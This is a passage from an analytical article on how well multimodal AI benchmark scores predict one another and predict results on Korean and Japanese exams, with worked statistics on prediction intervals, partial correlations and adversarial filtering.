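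A direct check is to leave out one family, refit the line and see how well it predicts the missing models. Without the LLaVA models, the ten-option slope moves from 1.04 to 1.09, and the new line's predictions for the six LLaVA models are off by 1.7 points on average. The screenshot slope moves from 1.17 to 1.36, and the predictions are off by 6.6 points on average, ranging from 8 points too high for LLaVA-OneVision-72B to 12 points too low for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Errors on a left-out family are the relevant ones for a buyer considering a model from a developer not in the data.

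### How far to trust a prediction for the next model

Suppose a new model scores 60% on MMMU. The ten-option line predicts 43% and the screenshot line 35%. A 95% prediction interval around such a figure is

prediction ± t × s × √( 1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)² )

where s is again the typical residual, and t, here 2.09, allows for the small number of models. The interval is 39 to 47% for ten options and 25 to 46% for screenshots. The first could be useful to someone who needs a rough idea of the level. The second covers everything from a poor model to one near the top of the 2024 table.

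The prediction interval is wider than the shaded band that often surrounds a trend line, as in the figures of Recht and colleagues and Taori and colleagues. That band shows the uncertainty about where the line lies. For the screenshots, at an MMMU score of 60%, the band would extend 2.7 points to either side of the line, compared with 10.5 for the prediction interval. With thousands of models, the band would shrink to almost nothing, but new models would still scatter around the line as much as before.

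Even the prediction interval assumes that the new model resembles the old ones. An interval calculated from the other ten model families excludes the screenshot scores of two of the six LLaVA models, though it should exclude only one score in twenty. Both models score about as well as guessing would, so the errors come from fitting a straight line as much as from the change of family.

A family that clearly behaves differently can have its own line. The LLaVA models' screenshot scores rise by only 0.4 points for each point on MMMU, against 1.36 for the others. But the LLaVA slope is fitted to only six models, two of which scored at about chance level, and without those two it is 0.7. Most families have even fewer models. A line fitted to three models has one degree of freedom left, and its prediction interval will usually be too wide to use. A hierarchical model, like the one in *Computational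 Typology*, is a compromise that gives each family its own offset from a shared line and pulls that offset towards zero when the family has few members. For a family with no members in the data, the offset is unknown, so the interval has to be wider to allow for the usual spread between families. The easiest way to narrow it is to run one or two models from that family on the domain set.

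## How well multimodal benchmarks predict one another across many models

MMMU and MMMU-Pro cover the same subjects and share many questions, so their scores were bound to agree to some extent. A hospital's X-ray questions have much less in common with MMMU. Whether MMMU scores predict performance on those questions depends on how much of a model's score comes from general ability, which helps on every test, rather than from abilities that help only on some tests.

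### The one-factor theory

In the simplest theory, each model has a single ability, g, and its score on a task is

score = a + b × g + e

where a reflects how easy the task is, b how much general ability matters for it, and e everything else, including special skills and luck with the questions. The shared ability g is a general factor. Charles Spearman, after whom the rank correlation is named, proposed one in 1904 to explain why children who do well in one school subject tend to do well in the others.

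If e is small, any broad benchmark will work as a predictor, and few people need a separate test for X-rays. If e is large and reflects real skills, the best model for X-rays may rank in the middle on MMMU.

Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models*, tested 45 open models on 13 document tasks, such as copying out the text of a page, listing the names on it, answering questions about tables, summarising and translating. Scores on any two of these tasks correlate at 0.66 on average. If g were the only thing the tasks had in common and mattered equally for all of them, each task would correlate with g at √0.66, or 0.81, and g would account for 66% of the variation in its scores. The remaining third would be e, which is large enough to matter to a buyer.

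### Benchmarks that overlap

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, define the redundancy of a benchmark as its average rank correlation with the others in its field:

ρ(Yᵢ) = (1 / (l − 1)) × Σ corr(Kᵢ, Kⱼ), summed over all j other than i

Here l is the number of benchmarks and Kᵢ is the ranking of the models on benchmark i. With four benchmarks, each one's redundancy is the average of three correlations. A value near 1 means the benchmark adds almost nothing to what the others show about the ranking of the models.

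Zhang and colleagues applied this to 37 models on four tests of visual mathematics (MathVista, MathVision, MathVerse and DynaMath) and found that the correlations were "not particularly strong", even though all four tests are meant to measure the same ability. MathVista correlated least with the others. Between 30 and 40% of its questions are not really mathematics, including general questions about photos and charts. When they removed the general questions, its correlation with the other tests rose significantly. This counts against the one-factor theory, because if only g mattered, the subject of the questions should make little difference.

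The same formula can also measure how skills correlate within a single benchmark. Zhang and colleagues applied it to MMBench, a general test of about 20 visual skills, from reading text to recognising celebrities. They calculated the correlations separately for the 50 models with the highest overall scores and the 50 with the lowest. Among the bottom 50, most pairs of skills correlate above 0.6. Among the top 50, the correlations are noticeably lower, and celebrity recognition, which depends on knowledge, is nearly independent of the other skills.

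The study's explanation is that weak models lack the basics, so improving those raises every score, while strong models already have the basics and differ in more specialised ways. Range restriction could produce the same contrast if the top 50 models are closer together in ability, and the study does not separate the two explanations. The cause hardly matters to a buyer, because skills are least correlated among the strong models, which are the ones a buyer would consider.

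Zhang and colleagues also asked how many questions a benchmark needs. They drew random subsets from 18 benchmarks, including MMMU, and compared the models' order on each subset with their order on the full test. For most benchmarks, half the questions were enough for a rank correlation above 0.95. To recover the actual scores with an R² above 0.95 took more than 90% of the questions. Order is much easier to predict than level, even when the new questions come from the same test. (The subsets are also part of the full tests, so these figures are on the generous side.)

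### Filling in a grid of scores

If scores on different tests are closely related, a model's scores on some tests should predict its score on one it has never taken. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?*, took the scores of 108 models on 176 datasets, hid some of them and tried to predict the hidden scores. They split large benchmarks by task, so MMMU's 30 subjects count as 30 datasets.

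Their method is matrix factorization, which online shops use to guess how a customer would rate a film. It works as follows:

1. Put the visible scores on a common scale, so that they show how far each one lies from the average.
2. Give each model a short list of unknown numbers, u, and each dataset a list of the same length, v. Zhao and colleagues use ten numbers per list.
3. Let the predicted score be u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u₁₀v₁₀.
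4. Find the lists that best reproduce the visible scores, with a penalty for large numbers so that the lists don't simply memorise the data.
5. Multiply the lists together to fill in the hidden scores.

In an invented example with two numbers per list, a model has u = (1.2, −0.5) and a dataset has v = (0.9, 0.6). The prediction is 1.2 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.78, which is somewhat above average. The first number might reflect general strength and the second the ability to read small print, though the method does not label them. With one number per list, the method would reduce to the one-factor theory.

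Zhao and colleagues repeat the fit many times with slightly different lists. They mark a score as uncertain if the predictions for it vary widely.

The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, on tests scored by accuracy. The comparison method takes the mean of the model's average, the dataset's average and the whole grid's average.

| Share of scores hidden | Matrix factorization | Simple averages |
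|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.3 | 16.1 |
| 60% | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| 80% | 11.4 | 16.6 |
| 90% | 15.3 | 17.4 |
| 95% | 22.8 | 19.1 |

When 20% of the accuracy scores are hidden, the predictions account for 92% of the variation in them. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable. Each MMMU subject has just 30 validation questions, so no method could predict a score near 50% much more closely than its standard error of 9 points.

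Two other features of the study make its results look better than a buyer should expect. The simple averages are a weak baseline because they give a model's own average only a third of the weight. Also, 63 of the 108 models come from Prismatic, a single research project that trained many variants of one design, and a hidden score is much easier to predict when dozens of similar models have scores on the same benchmark.

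Zhao and colleagues also found that a few dimensions hold most of the information in the grid, and that about ten are enough for good predictions. This suggests that there is one dominant factor and several smaller ones that also improve predictions.

The method's predicted order of the models has a rank correlation of 0.95 with the true order, but the model it ranks first on a dataset is the best one only 69% of the time. Filling every hidden cell with the overall average does better, at 75%. This approach gives every hidden model the same score, so nearly all of its successes must be cases where the best model's score was never hidden. Picking the best of the models already tested therefore worked better than trusting the predictions for the untested ones. An extended version of the method raised the success rate to 87% when only the 30% of predictions with the least uncertainty were kept.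 In a much sparser grid, the rank correlation fell to 0.73, and both the method and the overall average identified the best model about one time in five.

New models were harder to predict than new tests. When Zhao and colleagues added recent benchmarks and revealed 20% of the new scores, their method's predictions of older models' scores on the new tests were off by 3.2 points, compared with 3.7 for simple averages. For new models on old tests, the method did slightly worse than simple averages until they revealed more scores. They suggest this is because new models often have new designs and make large jumps in performance. People usually consult MMMU because a new model has come out, which is the case the method predicted less well.

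### From text scores to visual scores

The case for a general factor would be stronger if text-only tests could predict visual scores. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*. Most vision-language models consist of an ordinary language model, called the backbone, with an image-processing component attached. Li and colleagues attached the same image component to 34 backbones from seven families and trained them all on the same data. They then used the backbones' scores on text tests to predict how well the finished models would do on visual tests.

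They first reduced the text scores to one number, S, using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across the models, then the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Three such components covered over 95% of the variation in text scores. S is a weighted mix of the components, with the weights chosen to predict visual accuracy. The formula is

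P = A × S + (B₀ − Bₘ × S) × ln D + P₀

P is the average accuracy on 35 visual benchmarks, including MMMU, and D is the amount of image-and-text training data. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term is the backbone's contribution from the start. The second is the gain from visual training, which grows more slowly as D increases. Because Bₘ is positive, strong backbones gain less from additional data than weak ones.

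Across 32 backbones, the formula's predictions of the visual average were off by a mean of 1.3 points. For two 72-billion-parameter backbones, far larger than most of those used to fit the formula, the mean error over training was 1.2 points.

This is strong evidence that general ability carries over from text to images, but a buyer should expect larger errors. Li and colleagues gave every model the same image component and training, which removed much of what makes commercial models differ. They also predicted an average of 35 tests, where a model's strengths and weaknesses on individual tests largely cancel out. If a model typically scores 6 points above or below its general level on any single test, and these departures are unrelated, the typical departure in the average is 6/√35, or about 1 point. A buyer with one domain-specific test would face the full 6 points.

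Across 17 public models, the average text score and the average score on eight visual benchmarks have a rank correlation of 0.79. That is high, given that the text score involves no images.

Li and colleagues fitted each family separately and found that A was 0.36 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen3, so the same gain on text tests went with a smaller visual gain in the Qwen3 family. They suspect that Qwen3's developers tuned it towards text benchmarks. However, the Llama figure is based on only four backbones, and the families also differ in how much they gain from visual training.

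### Fresh questions for an old test

If scores reflect lasting abilities, they should also stay similar when the questions change. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt MMBench with 5,900 new questions about recently collected images. AI models found the images, wrote the questions and checked the answers, for about $30 per update. In manual checks, 96% of the answers were correct.

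Liu and colleagues ran six models on the old and new versions. The overall scores correlate at 0.89 and the rankings at 0.83, so they conclude that the order of the models is largely preserved. With only six models, however, the 95% confidence interval for the score correlation runs from 0.27 to 0.99. All six models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the high correlation isn't due to large differences in model size.

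When each point is one model's score on one skill, the correlation drops to 0.52. Part of the drop is due to sampling error, since each skill has a few hundred questions. But someone choosing a model for one skill should expect much less agreement between the two versions than the overall scores suggest.

Liu and colleagues also built a second new version, replacing OpenAI's GPT with models from the Qwen family in the steps that specify the tasks and collect the data. The overall scores on the two new versions can be compared directly:

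| Model | GPT-based version | Qwen-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.1 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 83.0 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.4 | 82.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 77.2 | 74.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 74.8 | 72.1 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 73.9 | 70.7 |

The bottom three models keep their places and the top three reverse their order between the two versions, but the two sets of scores still correlate at 0.92. On 5,900 questions, a gap of about 1.4 points between two models is statistically significant. Qwen2.5-VL leads Qwen3-VL by 2.7 points on the first version and trails it by 2.5 on the second, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the versions are of similar size. It also matters which models helped to make the test. Qwen3-VL comes first on the version it helped to build, which looks suspicious, although Qwen2.5-VL, from the same developer, got no such benefit.

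### What is left after removing general ability

Gabburo and colleagues report a raw correlation of 0.66 between tasks, which falls to 0.09 once they remove each model's general ability. The 0.09 does not establish their conclusion that the tasks are "largely independent". If the tasks were largely independent, a general benchmark would be of little use for choosing a model for any particular document task.

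The 0.09 is an average of partial correlations. The partial correlation between tasks x and y, controlling for a third score z, is

r(xy·z) = ( r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz) ) / √( (1 − r(xz)²) × (1 − r(yz)²) )

The partial correlation between x and y, controlling for z, is the correlation between the residuals of two trend lines, one predicting x from z and the other predicting y from z. For example, it was 0.37 for the typed and screenshot questions in MMMU-Pro, with MMMU as z. A positive value means that models that score higher on x than z predicts also tend to score higher than predicted on y.

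Gabburo and colleagues had no outside measure of general ability, so they used the mean of the remaining tasks as z. Removing a mean can itself lower correlations. Suppose there were only two tasks and z were the average of both. A model 5 points above its own average on one task would have to be 5 points below it on the other, so the remainders would correlate at −1. With 13 tasks the effect is weaker. If all the tasks depend equally on g and share nothing else, removing the mean of all 13 leaves an average correlation of −1/12, or about −0.08.

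Leaving out both tasks in the pair and using the mean of the other eleven avoids this. But eleven tasks measure g imperfectly, so a little general ability stays behind in both residuals. With a raw correlation of 0.66 between every pair of tasks, the mean of eleven correlates with each remaining task at 0.79, and the formula gives

(0.66 − 0.79²) / (1 − 0.79²) = 0.08

(calculated with unrounded figures). If each task's mean leaves out only that task and still includes its partner, the result is −0.08 again.

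So if the one-factor theory were exactly true, the average would fall from 0.66 to somewhere between −0.08 and 0.08. Gabburo and colleagues observed 0.09, which is about what one would expect if general ability were the only thing the tasks had in common. This doesn't settle how large or how real the special skills are. The original 0.66 still holds, so a buyer who knows a model's scores on the other tasks still knows a lot about its score on this one.

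Comparing the pairs of tasks gives better evidence for separate skills. Under the one-factor theory, all the partial correlations should be about equal. Seven of the 78 pairs join tasks of the same kind, such as two sorts of classification or two sorts of transcription. Their partial correlations average 0.38, against 0.07 for the other 71 pairs. When Gabburo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the pairs 20,000 times, only 0.9% of the shuffles produced a difference that large. Tasks of the same kind often share a scoring method and an answer format as well as a skill, so the 0.38 may overstate how much skill they share. Still, some abilities seem to be correlated beyond what general strength explains.

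### Three models behind a trade-off

Gabburo and colleagues also report a tradeoff between transcribing text and extracting meaning from it. Some models copy out text very well but are poor at picking out the names in it. To check where this tradeoff comes from, the figures below are new calculations from their main table, which covers the best model from each of 22 families. General ability is measured by the mean of the other eleven tasks.

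| | All 22 models | Without three OCR models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between text extraction and name extraction | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Partial correlation | −0.56 | 0.03 |
| Typical error when predicting text extraction | 12.9 points | 9.1 points |
| Typical error when predicting name extraction | 5.5 points | 3.6 points |

The trade-off comes from the three models that specialise in OCR (optical character recognition, which turns pictures of text into text). The clearest case is dots.ocr, which scores 75.6% on text extraction and 0.3% on name extraction. It answers every prompt with a description of the page layout, so its 0.3% reflects a failure to follow instructions more than an inability to recognise names. Among the other 19 models, being unusually good at copying text does not predict a higher or lower score on name extraction.

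These results support both theories. For general-purpose models, scores on the other eleven tasks predict name extraction scores to within about 4 points, as the one-factor theory would suggest. For a model trained for one purpose, the same prediction can be badly wrong. Nanonets-OCR-s, another of the three OCR models, is in the lower half of the 22 models by its average over the other tasks, yet only one model beats it at text extraction. Someone who needed a model only for transcription would have overlooked it if they had chosen by that average.

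Some of the remaining variation comes from how the test was made. A Qwen model wrote most of this benchmark's questions and reference answers, and Qwen models score 7.8 points higher on average than other models of the same size. The advantage is 16 points on converting pages to Markdown, where the score depends on matching the reference closely, but 0.5 points on summaries that only have to meet a stated condition, such as a word limit. Gabburo and colleagues attribute part of the lead to Qwen models formatting their answers like the model that wrote the questions. Shared formatting habits can move a whole model family off the trend on one domain-specific benchmark even if its models are no better at the tasks.

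### A second factor, with vision at one end

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the research group Epoch AI applied principal component analysis to published benchmark scores. The first component is general capability, to which nearly all the benchmarks contribute. The second captures a pattern that general capability doesn't explain. It separates models that are strong at agentic tasks (multi-step work with tools) but weak at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models were the clearest examples of the first group, so the component is called "Claudiness".

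"Weak at vision" here means weak for a model of that general capability. A model with a lot of Claudiness can still beat most others on visual tests if its general capability is high enough. When all benchmarks count positively towards the first component, the second has to weight some positively and others negatively. The method doesn't require vision to be at one end of that contrast, so its position there is a finding about the models of 2025.

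The choice of general benchmark therefore matters when predicting visual scores. An overall index dominated by coding and tool use will tend to overestimate how well Claude models do on a visual task. MMMU should overestimate them less because it contains images, but its scores also depend on expert knowledge. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beats Qwen3.5-27B on expert knowledge but trails it on spatial questions.

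### Correlations from a handful of models

The studies above mostly use dozens of models. New benchmarks often come with a correlation calculated from far fewer, so even a high correlation is much less reliable than it looks.

OmniVCBench has a reported correlation of 0.94 across eleven models, but only 0.21 among the four proprietary ones. The usual 95% confidence interval for the eleven models is 0.78 to 0.98, so they do show a relationship. The interval for the four proprietary models runs from −0.94 to 0.97, which is too wide to show whether the relationship holds among the models that a buyer might be choosing between.

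For Visual Room 2.0, the reported Pearson correlation is 0.81 and the Spearman correlation is 0.15. As with the five invented models, a few outlying scores can keep the Pearson correlation high. Here they could do so even if the other models were in almost random order. The Spearman correlation is the better guide for choosing among those other models.

PerceptionRubrics has a perfect rank correlation across five models. Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders, so the probability of a perfect match by chance is 1 in 120. The result is decent evidence of some relationship but poor evidence of a perfect one, because adding a sixth model that came first on one test and last on the other would lower the correlation from 1 to 0.14.

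Small numbers of questions can also have the opposite effect, making abilities look more separate than they are. In Claw-Eval, a benchmark for AI agents, different models lead in different domains, but this would happen even if the models were equally good in every domain, because each domain has only 22 to 52 tasks. If two models each complete about half the tasks, the gap between them must reach about 30 percentage points in the smallest domain, and 19 in the largest, to be statistically significant in an unpaired test.

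## Native Korean and Japanese exams

If one general ability accounts for most of a model's score, MMMU should predict results on a similar exam from another country. *KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026), released in April, is a good test of this. Its 3,466 questions come from Korean civil service tests, technical qualifications, job-competency exams and academic olympiads, and none are translated from MMMU. They cover nine disciplines, of which engineering is the largest, and 82% are multiple choice with a single right answer.

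Lee and colleagues started with 68,214 questions and used adversarial filtering, giving the questions to four models in turn and discarding each one that a model answered correctly. Only 5% of the questions remained, so scores are far lower than on MMMU. The best of the 17 open models got 42%. Because of the cost, nine proprietary models answered only a smaller set of especially hard questions.

### The order on the full exam

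The developers' own MMMU scores for eight of the larger open models come from the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) and Meta's *Llama 4* page. The residuals below are from a new trend line fitted to these eight models. The last two columns cover 300 questions that require knowledge of Korea.

| Model | MMMU | KMMMU | Residual | Korean-knowledge questions | Controlled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
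| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 80.6 | 42.1 | +2.1 | 30.2 | −11.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 78.7 | 39.4 | +0.8 | 27.1 | −13.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 78.1 | 37.8 | −0.4 | 28.3 | −10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct | 76.0 | 35.7 | −1.1 | 26.2 | −8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Thinking | 76.0 | 35.5 | −1.2 | 26.7 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Instruct | 74.2 | 29.5 | −6.0 | 22.0 | −6.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73.4 | 39.0 | +4.1 | 28.4 | −12.4 |
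| Llama 4 Scout | 69.4 | 33.7 | +1.7 | 27.4 | −8.0 |

The two models that lead on MMMU also lead on KMMMU. The six Qwen models rank in the same order on both, except that two tie on MMMU and are 0.2 points apart on KMMMU. Across all eight models, however, R² is only 0.41 and Spearman's ρ is 0.71. This is partly because the MMMU scores span just 11 points, but the main reason is Llama 4, whose Maverick model ranks seventh on MMMU and third on KMMMU.

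A line fitted to the six Qwen models alone fits well (R² 0.93) and predicts 30% for Maverick and 22% for Scout, but they scored 39% and 34%. Both scores are above the 95% prediction intervals, though intervals based on six models from one family are not very reliable. On these exams, a buyer could have relied on MMMU to compare Qwen models with each other but would have been misled when comparing them with Llama.

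Llama 4's advantage disappears on the questions that need Korean knowledge, where both Llama models score within the Qwen range, so it doesn't seem to come from knowing more about Korea. Unfinished Qwen answers, which count as wrong, could explain the advantage. When annotators checked 100 outputs per model, 31% from Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking had no complete final answer, compared with 22% and 18% from the two 30B versions and 1% from GPT-5 mini. They didn't check Llama. The sample had equal shares of each question format, so the rates on the full exam may differ, but the Qwen scores probably understate what those models can solve.

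### Questions that need Korean knowledge

The 300 questions in KMMMU-Local depend on Korean laws, official standards, institutions, geography or culture. On the full exam, Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct scores 39.4% and HyperCLOVAX-SEED-Vision-3B, a small model from the Korean company Naver, scores 18.1%. They are much closer on the local questions, with 83 and 72 right. That difference is 3.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.6, so it is too small to tell which model is better on these questions.

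The two scores, 28% and 24%, are close to the 25% that guessing earns on a four-option question, so they are poor evidence that Korean training makes up for small size. All 11 models for which Lee and colleagues report scores on the local questions are near chance there, at 22 to 30%, while their scores on the other questions range from 18 to 43%.

Lee and colleagues also compare each model's local and non-local scores. Because more than half of the local questions come from law and from business and public administration, they calculate the gap within each discipline, then average the gaps, weighted by each discipline's share of the exam. This controlled gap is −13.4 points for Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct (95% interval −19.3 to −7.4) and +5.2 points for HyperCLOVAX.

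The counterexample is VARCO-VISION-2.0-14B, another Korean-focused model, with a controlled gap of −4.2. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that a Korean focus doesn't reliably help. That may be true, but the gap is weak evidence for it. VARCO gets 26.1% of the local questions right and HyperCLOVAX 24.2%, so VARCO is, if anything, slightly better on them. Its gap is negative because it does much better than HyperCLOVAX on the other questions (27.7% against 17.6%). When every model scores around 27% on the local questions, the gap mostly reflects how well a model does on the others.

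HyperCLOVAX's positive gap may not reflect Korean knowledge either. Nearly all the law questions are single-answer multiple choice, while almost half of the natural science questions have several right answers or no options. A model that mostly guesses will therefore do better in disciplines like law, where local questions are common. Controlling for discipline removes much of this effect, but not the part caused by format differences within a discipline.

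Results on the Korean medical licensing exam are another reason not to assume that a model built for a country will do well on that country's exams. In *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026), 15 of 51 models passed the 2022 exam and 20 passed the 2023 one, but none of the five Korean-focused models passed either exam. Most of those five are small, so Korean training may still have helped them, but not enough to make up for whatever else they lacked.

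The gap between non-local and local questions varies widely by discipline, so the breakdown is more informative than the average. Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct correctly answers 69.5% of the non-local questions in business and public administration, but only 23.2% of the local ones. In law and ethics, its accuracy falls from 65.2% to 27.6%, although only 22 law questions are non-local. In engineering, the two scores are nearly the same (31.4% and 31.1%). Someone who needs a model for Korean regulations would learn little from its MMMU score, its overall KMMMU score, or even its score on law questions that aren't specific to Korea.

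### Knowledge or language?

To find out why the local questions are hard, Lee and colleagues translated the text and answer options of 200 of them into English, leaving the images unchanged. GPT-5's score fell from 42.5% in Korean to 29.0% in English, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 58.0% to 40.0%. If the models had trouble reading Korean, the translation should have raised their scores.

The drop is not due to chance. A McNemar test counts only the questions that a model gets right in one language and wrong in the other. GPT-5 got 33 questions right only in Korean and 6 only in English. If translation made no difference, the split should be about even, and one this lopsided would occur about once in 70,000 tries. For Gemini, the split was 38 to 2.

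Lee and colleagues conclude that the deficit is "localized knowledge, not Korean-language processing." The experiment shows only that Korean text isn't what holds these two models back. Translation doesn't remove knowledge from a model, so if missing knowledge were the only cause, the scores should have stayed the same. Something about the translated version made the questions harder.

There are several possible explanations. An English translation of a Korean legal term may no longer identify a single legal category. The images often contain Korean text, so the model has to match English options to Korean labels. The model may also know a fact but recall it only when it sees the Korean wording. One error that Lee and colleagues describe fits the first and third explanations, and involves both knowledge and language. Korean law defines a "small vehicle" by engine size and a "passenger vehicle"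 by number of seats. Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct read the table correctly, but in its reasoning it translated both terms into the same English expression and applied the wrong standard.

The experiment also lacks a control. If Lee and colleagues had translated 200 non-local questions in the same way, a similar drop would have suggested that the translation itself was the cause, and a smaller one that something particular about local content was. In addition, the gaps come from open models such as Qwen and Llama, but the translation test used GPT-5 and Gemini, which already did much better on the local questions.

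The gaps within disciplines are better evidence for the knowledge explanation because both groups of questions are in Korean, and a model that answers 69.5% of one group correctly can evidently read the language. But the local questions may simply require more recall of obscure rules, while the others can be solved from a table or chart in the image. Testing models on equally obscure questions about, say, American regulations would help show whether they lack knowledge of Korea in particular or of obscure rules in general.

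### What adversarial filtering does to a ranking

Lee and colleagues filtered a second time to make KMMMU-Adv, which consists of the 627 questions that Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking and GPT-5-nano all got wrong. Such a set is harder for nearly all models, but how much harder varies by model.

Suppose models A, B and C each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the test's makers keep only the 40 that A missed. A now scores 0%, at least if it repeats its answers. If B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, B still gets 60% of the remaining questions right. C is a relative of A and makes mostly the same mistakes, so that both are right on 54 of the original 100. C's score on the filtered test is

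P(C right, given A wrong) = (P(C right) − P(both right)) / (1 − P(A right))

which is (0.60 − 0.54) / 0.40, or 15%. Three equally good models now score 0, 15 and 60%.

Related models can make the same mistakes because they share training data, and sometimes because one learned from another. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes training the smaller models on answers from a stronger teacher model, a method called distillation.

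The results for the open models closely resemble the invented example. Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking ranks first of 17 on the full exam but last on KMMMU-Adv, where it scores 7.7%. The spread of its three runs would fit one run at about 0% and two at about 11.5%, as if one of the runs had been used for the filtering. Even 11.5% would put it third from last. VARCO-VISION-2.0-14B moves from ninth to first, with 19.6%, and the 1.7-billion-parameter version from twelfth to second.

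The other eight Qwen models also do much worse on KMMMU-Adv. They average 29.6% on the full exam, slightly more than the 28.4% average of the five models from outside the Qwen and Gemma families. On KMMMU-Adv they average 11.9%, compared with 15.8% for those five. The smallest of the three Gemma models scores highest of the three on KMMMU-Adv, but not on the full exam.

VARCO's first place isn't much of an achievement, though. If the single-answer questions on the full exam have four or five options, guessing would earn roughly 16 to 20%, and the mix of formats in KMMMU-Adv is probably similar. Most open models score below that. They can do worse than chance because filtering favours questions with an attractive wrong answer, which a model may choose more often than it would by guessing. VARCO also failed to give an answer in only 4% of its checked outputs, which helps when scores are all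 near the guessing rate.

Among the proprietary models, all from 2025, Gemini 3 Pro leads KMMMU-Adv with 52.4%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 45.1% and GPT-5 with 30.6%. Using GPT-5-nano as a filter probably lowered GPT-5's score, but two of the four models that filtered the full exam were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, which should have lowered the newer Gemini models' scores too. Gemini 3 Pro's 22-point lead over GPT-5 is also much larger than the roughly 5 points that the Qwen relatives lost compared with unrelated models. The lead is therefore probably real, but these scores don't reliably measure its size. That would require running both models on a random sample of the original 68,214 questions.

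The filter models' scores on KMMMU-Adv can't be used to judge how well MMMU predicts performance. GPT-5 mini scores 79.0% on MMMU at its high reasoning setting, and Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking scores 80.6%. On KMMMU-Adv they score 21.3% and 7.7%, respectively, which would misleadingly make MMMU look like a very poor predictor.

Filtering also concentrates errors in the answer key. When the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, and the filter keeps the question. Because the filter keeps only one question in twenty, even a low error rate in the source can become a much higher one in the final test. If 0.5% of the original questions (about 340) had faulty keys and most of them were kept, they would make up nearly a tenth of KMMMU. Five annotators checked the questions and keys against the original exams, so the true error rate may well be lower.

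### A Japanese exam with a built-in comparison

*JMMMU* (Onohara, Miyai and colleagues, 2024), the Japanese counterpart, separates language from culture more cleanly. It translates 720 questions from 24 MMMU subjects that are taught similarly in Japan, such as biology and electronics, including most of the text in the images. It replaces six subjects that depend more on culture with 600 new questions on Japanese art, Japanese heritage, Japanese history, and world history as Japanese textbooks present it. The researchers did not filter the questions by whether models got them wrong.

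Comparing a model's scores on the same questions in English and Japanese shows the effect of language. Comparing its scores on the translated and new questions, both in Japanese, shows whether a model that handles the language also knows the culture. This second comparison is imperfect because the subjects also differ. The translated questions are mostly about science, engineering, medicine and business, while the new ones are about art and history, which depend more on recall.

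In 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 52.1% on the shared questions in English. On the same questions translated into Japanese, they scored 51.8% and 50.6%. On the Japanese-specific questions, GPT-4o led by 66.7% to 51.0%, a gap more than five times its standard error. Scores on the shared questions, in either language, did not predict this gap.

Onohara and colleagues also ran the control that the Korean experiment lacked, comparing translation of the text alone with translation of both text and image on 360 questions. LLaVA-OneVision-7B fell from 45.0% to 38.3% with Japanese text, then to 35.6% when the images were translated too. CogVLM2-19B barely changed with Japanese text and gained 2.5 points when the images were translated too. A mismatch between text and image is therefore not always harmful, but changes of two or three points on 360 questions could be chance, the models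 were weak, and the translation went from English to Japanese.

Translation can also change how a model answers. GPT-4o's total scores in English and Japanese were almost the same, but it answered 28.6% of the questions correctly in only one of the two languages. In about 70% of the questions it got right only in Japanese, it reasoned before answering the Japanese version but not the English one, although the prompt told it to answer directly both times.

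Those models are long outdated. In *JMMMU-Pro*, Baek, Aizawa and colleagues (2025) tested 14 newer models on a corrected JMMMU. They turned its 50 open-ended questions into multiple choice and changed the marking, so the scores are not comparable with those from 2024. They also made a version in which the whole question is inside the image, as in the screenshot part of MMMU-Pro.

| Model | Translated from MMMU | Japanese-specific | Japanese-specific, all in the image |
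|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.4 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.6 | 85.5 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.4 | 55.8 | 47.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 50.4 | 53.3 | 28.0 |
| Heron-NVILA-Lite-15B (Japanese) | 42.6 | 59.2 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.4 | 54.0 | 46.7 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 40.8 | 38.0 | 28.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 39.7 | 43.3 | 29.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 38.9 | 43.8 | 26.5 |
| Sarashina2.2-Vision-3B (Japanese) | 36.7 | 61.5 | 54.0 |
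| Aya-Vision-8B | 35.6 | 40.3 | 27.0 |
| Sarashina2-Vision-14B (Japanese) | 32.4 | 43.2 | 32.3 |
| Sarashina2-Vision-8B (Japanese) | 30.1 | 51.0 | 27.0 |
| Pangea-7B | 29.4 | 47.2 | 21.7 |

Scores on the translated MMMU questions account for 80% of the variation in the Japanese-specific scores across all 14 models, but 12% among the 12 open models. Nearly all of the agreement comes from the two proprietary models, which are far ahead on both sets of questions.

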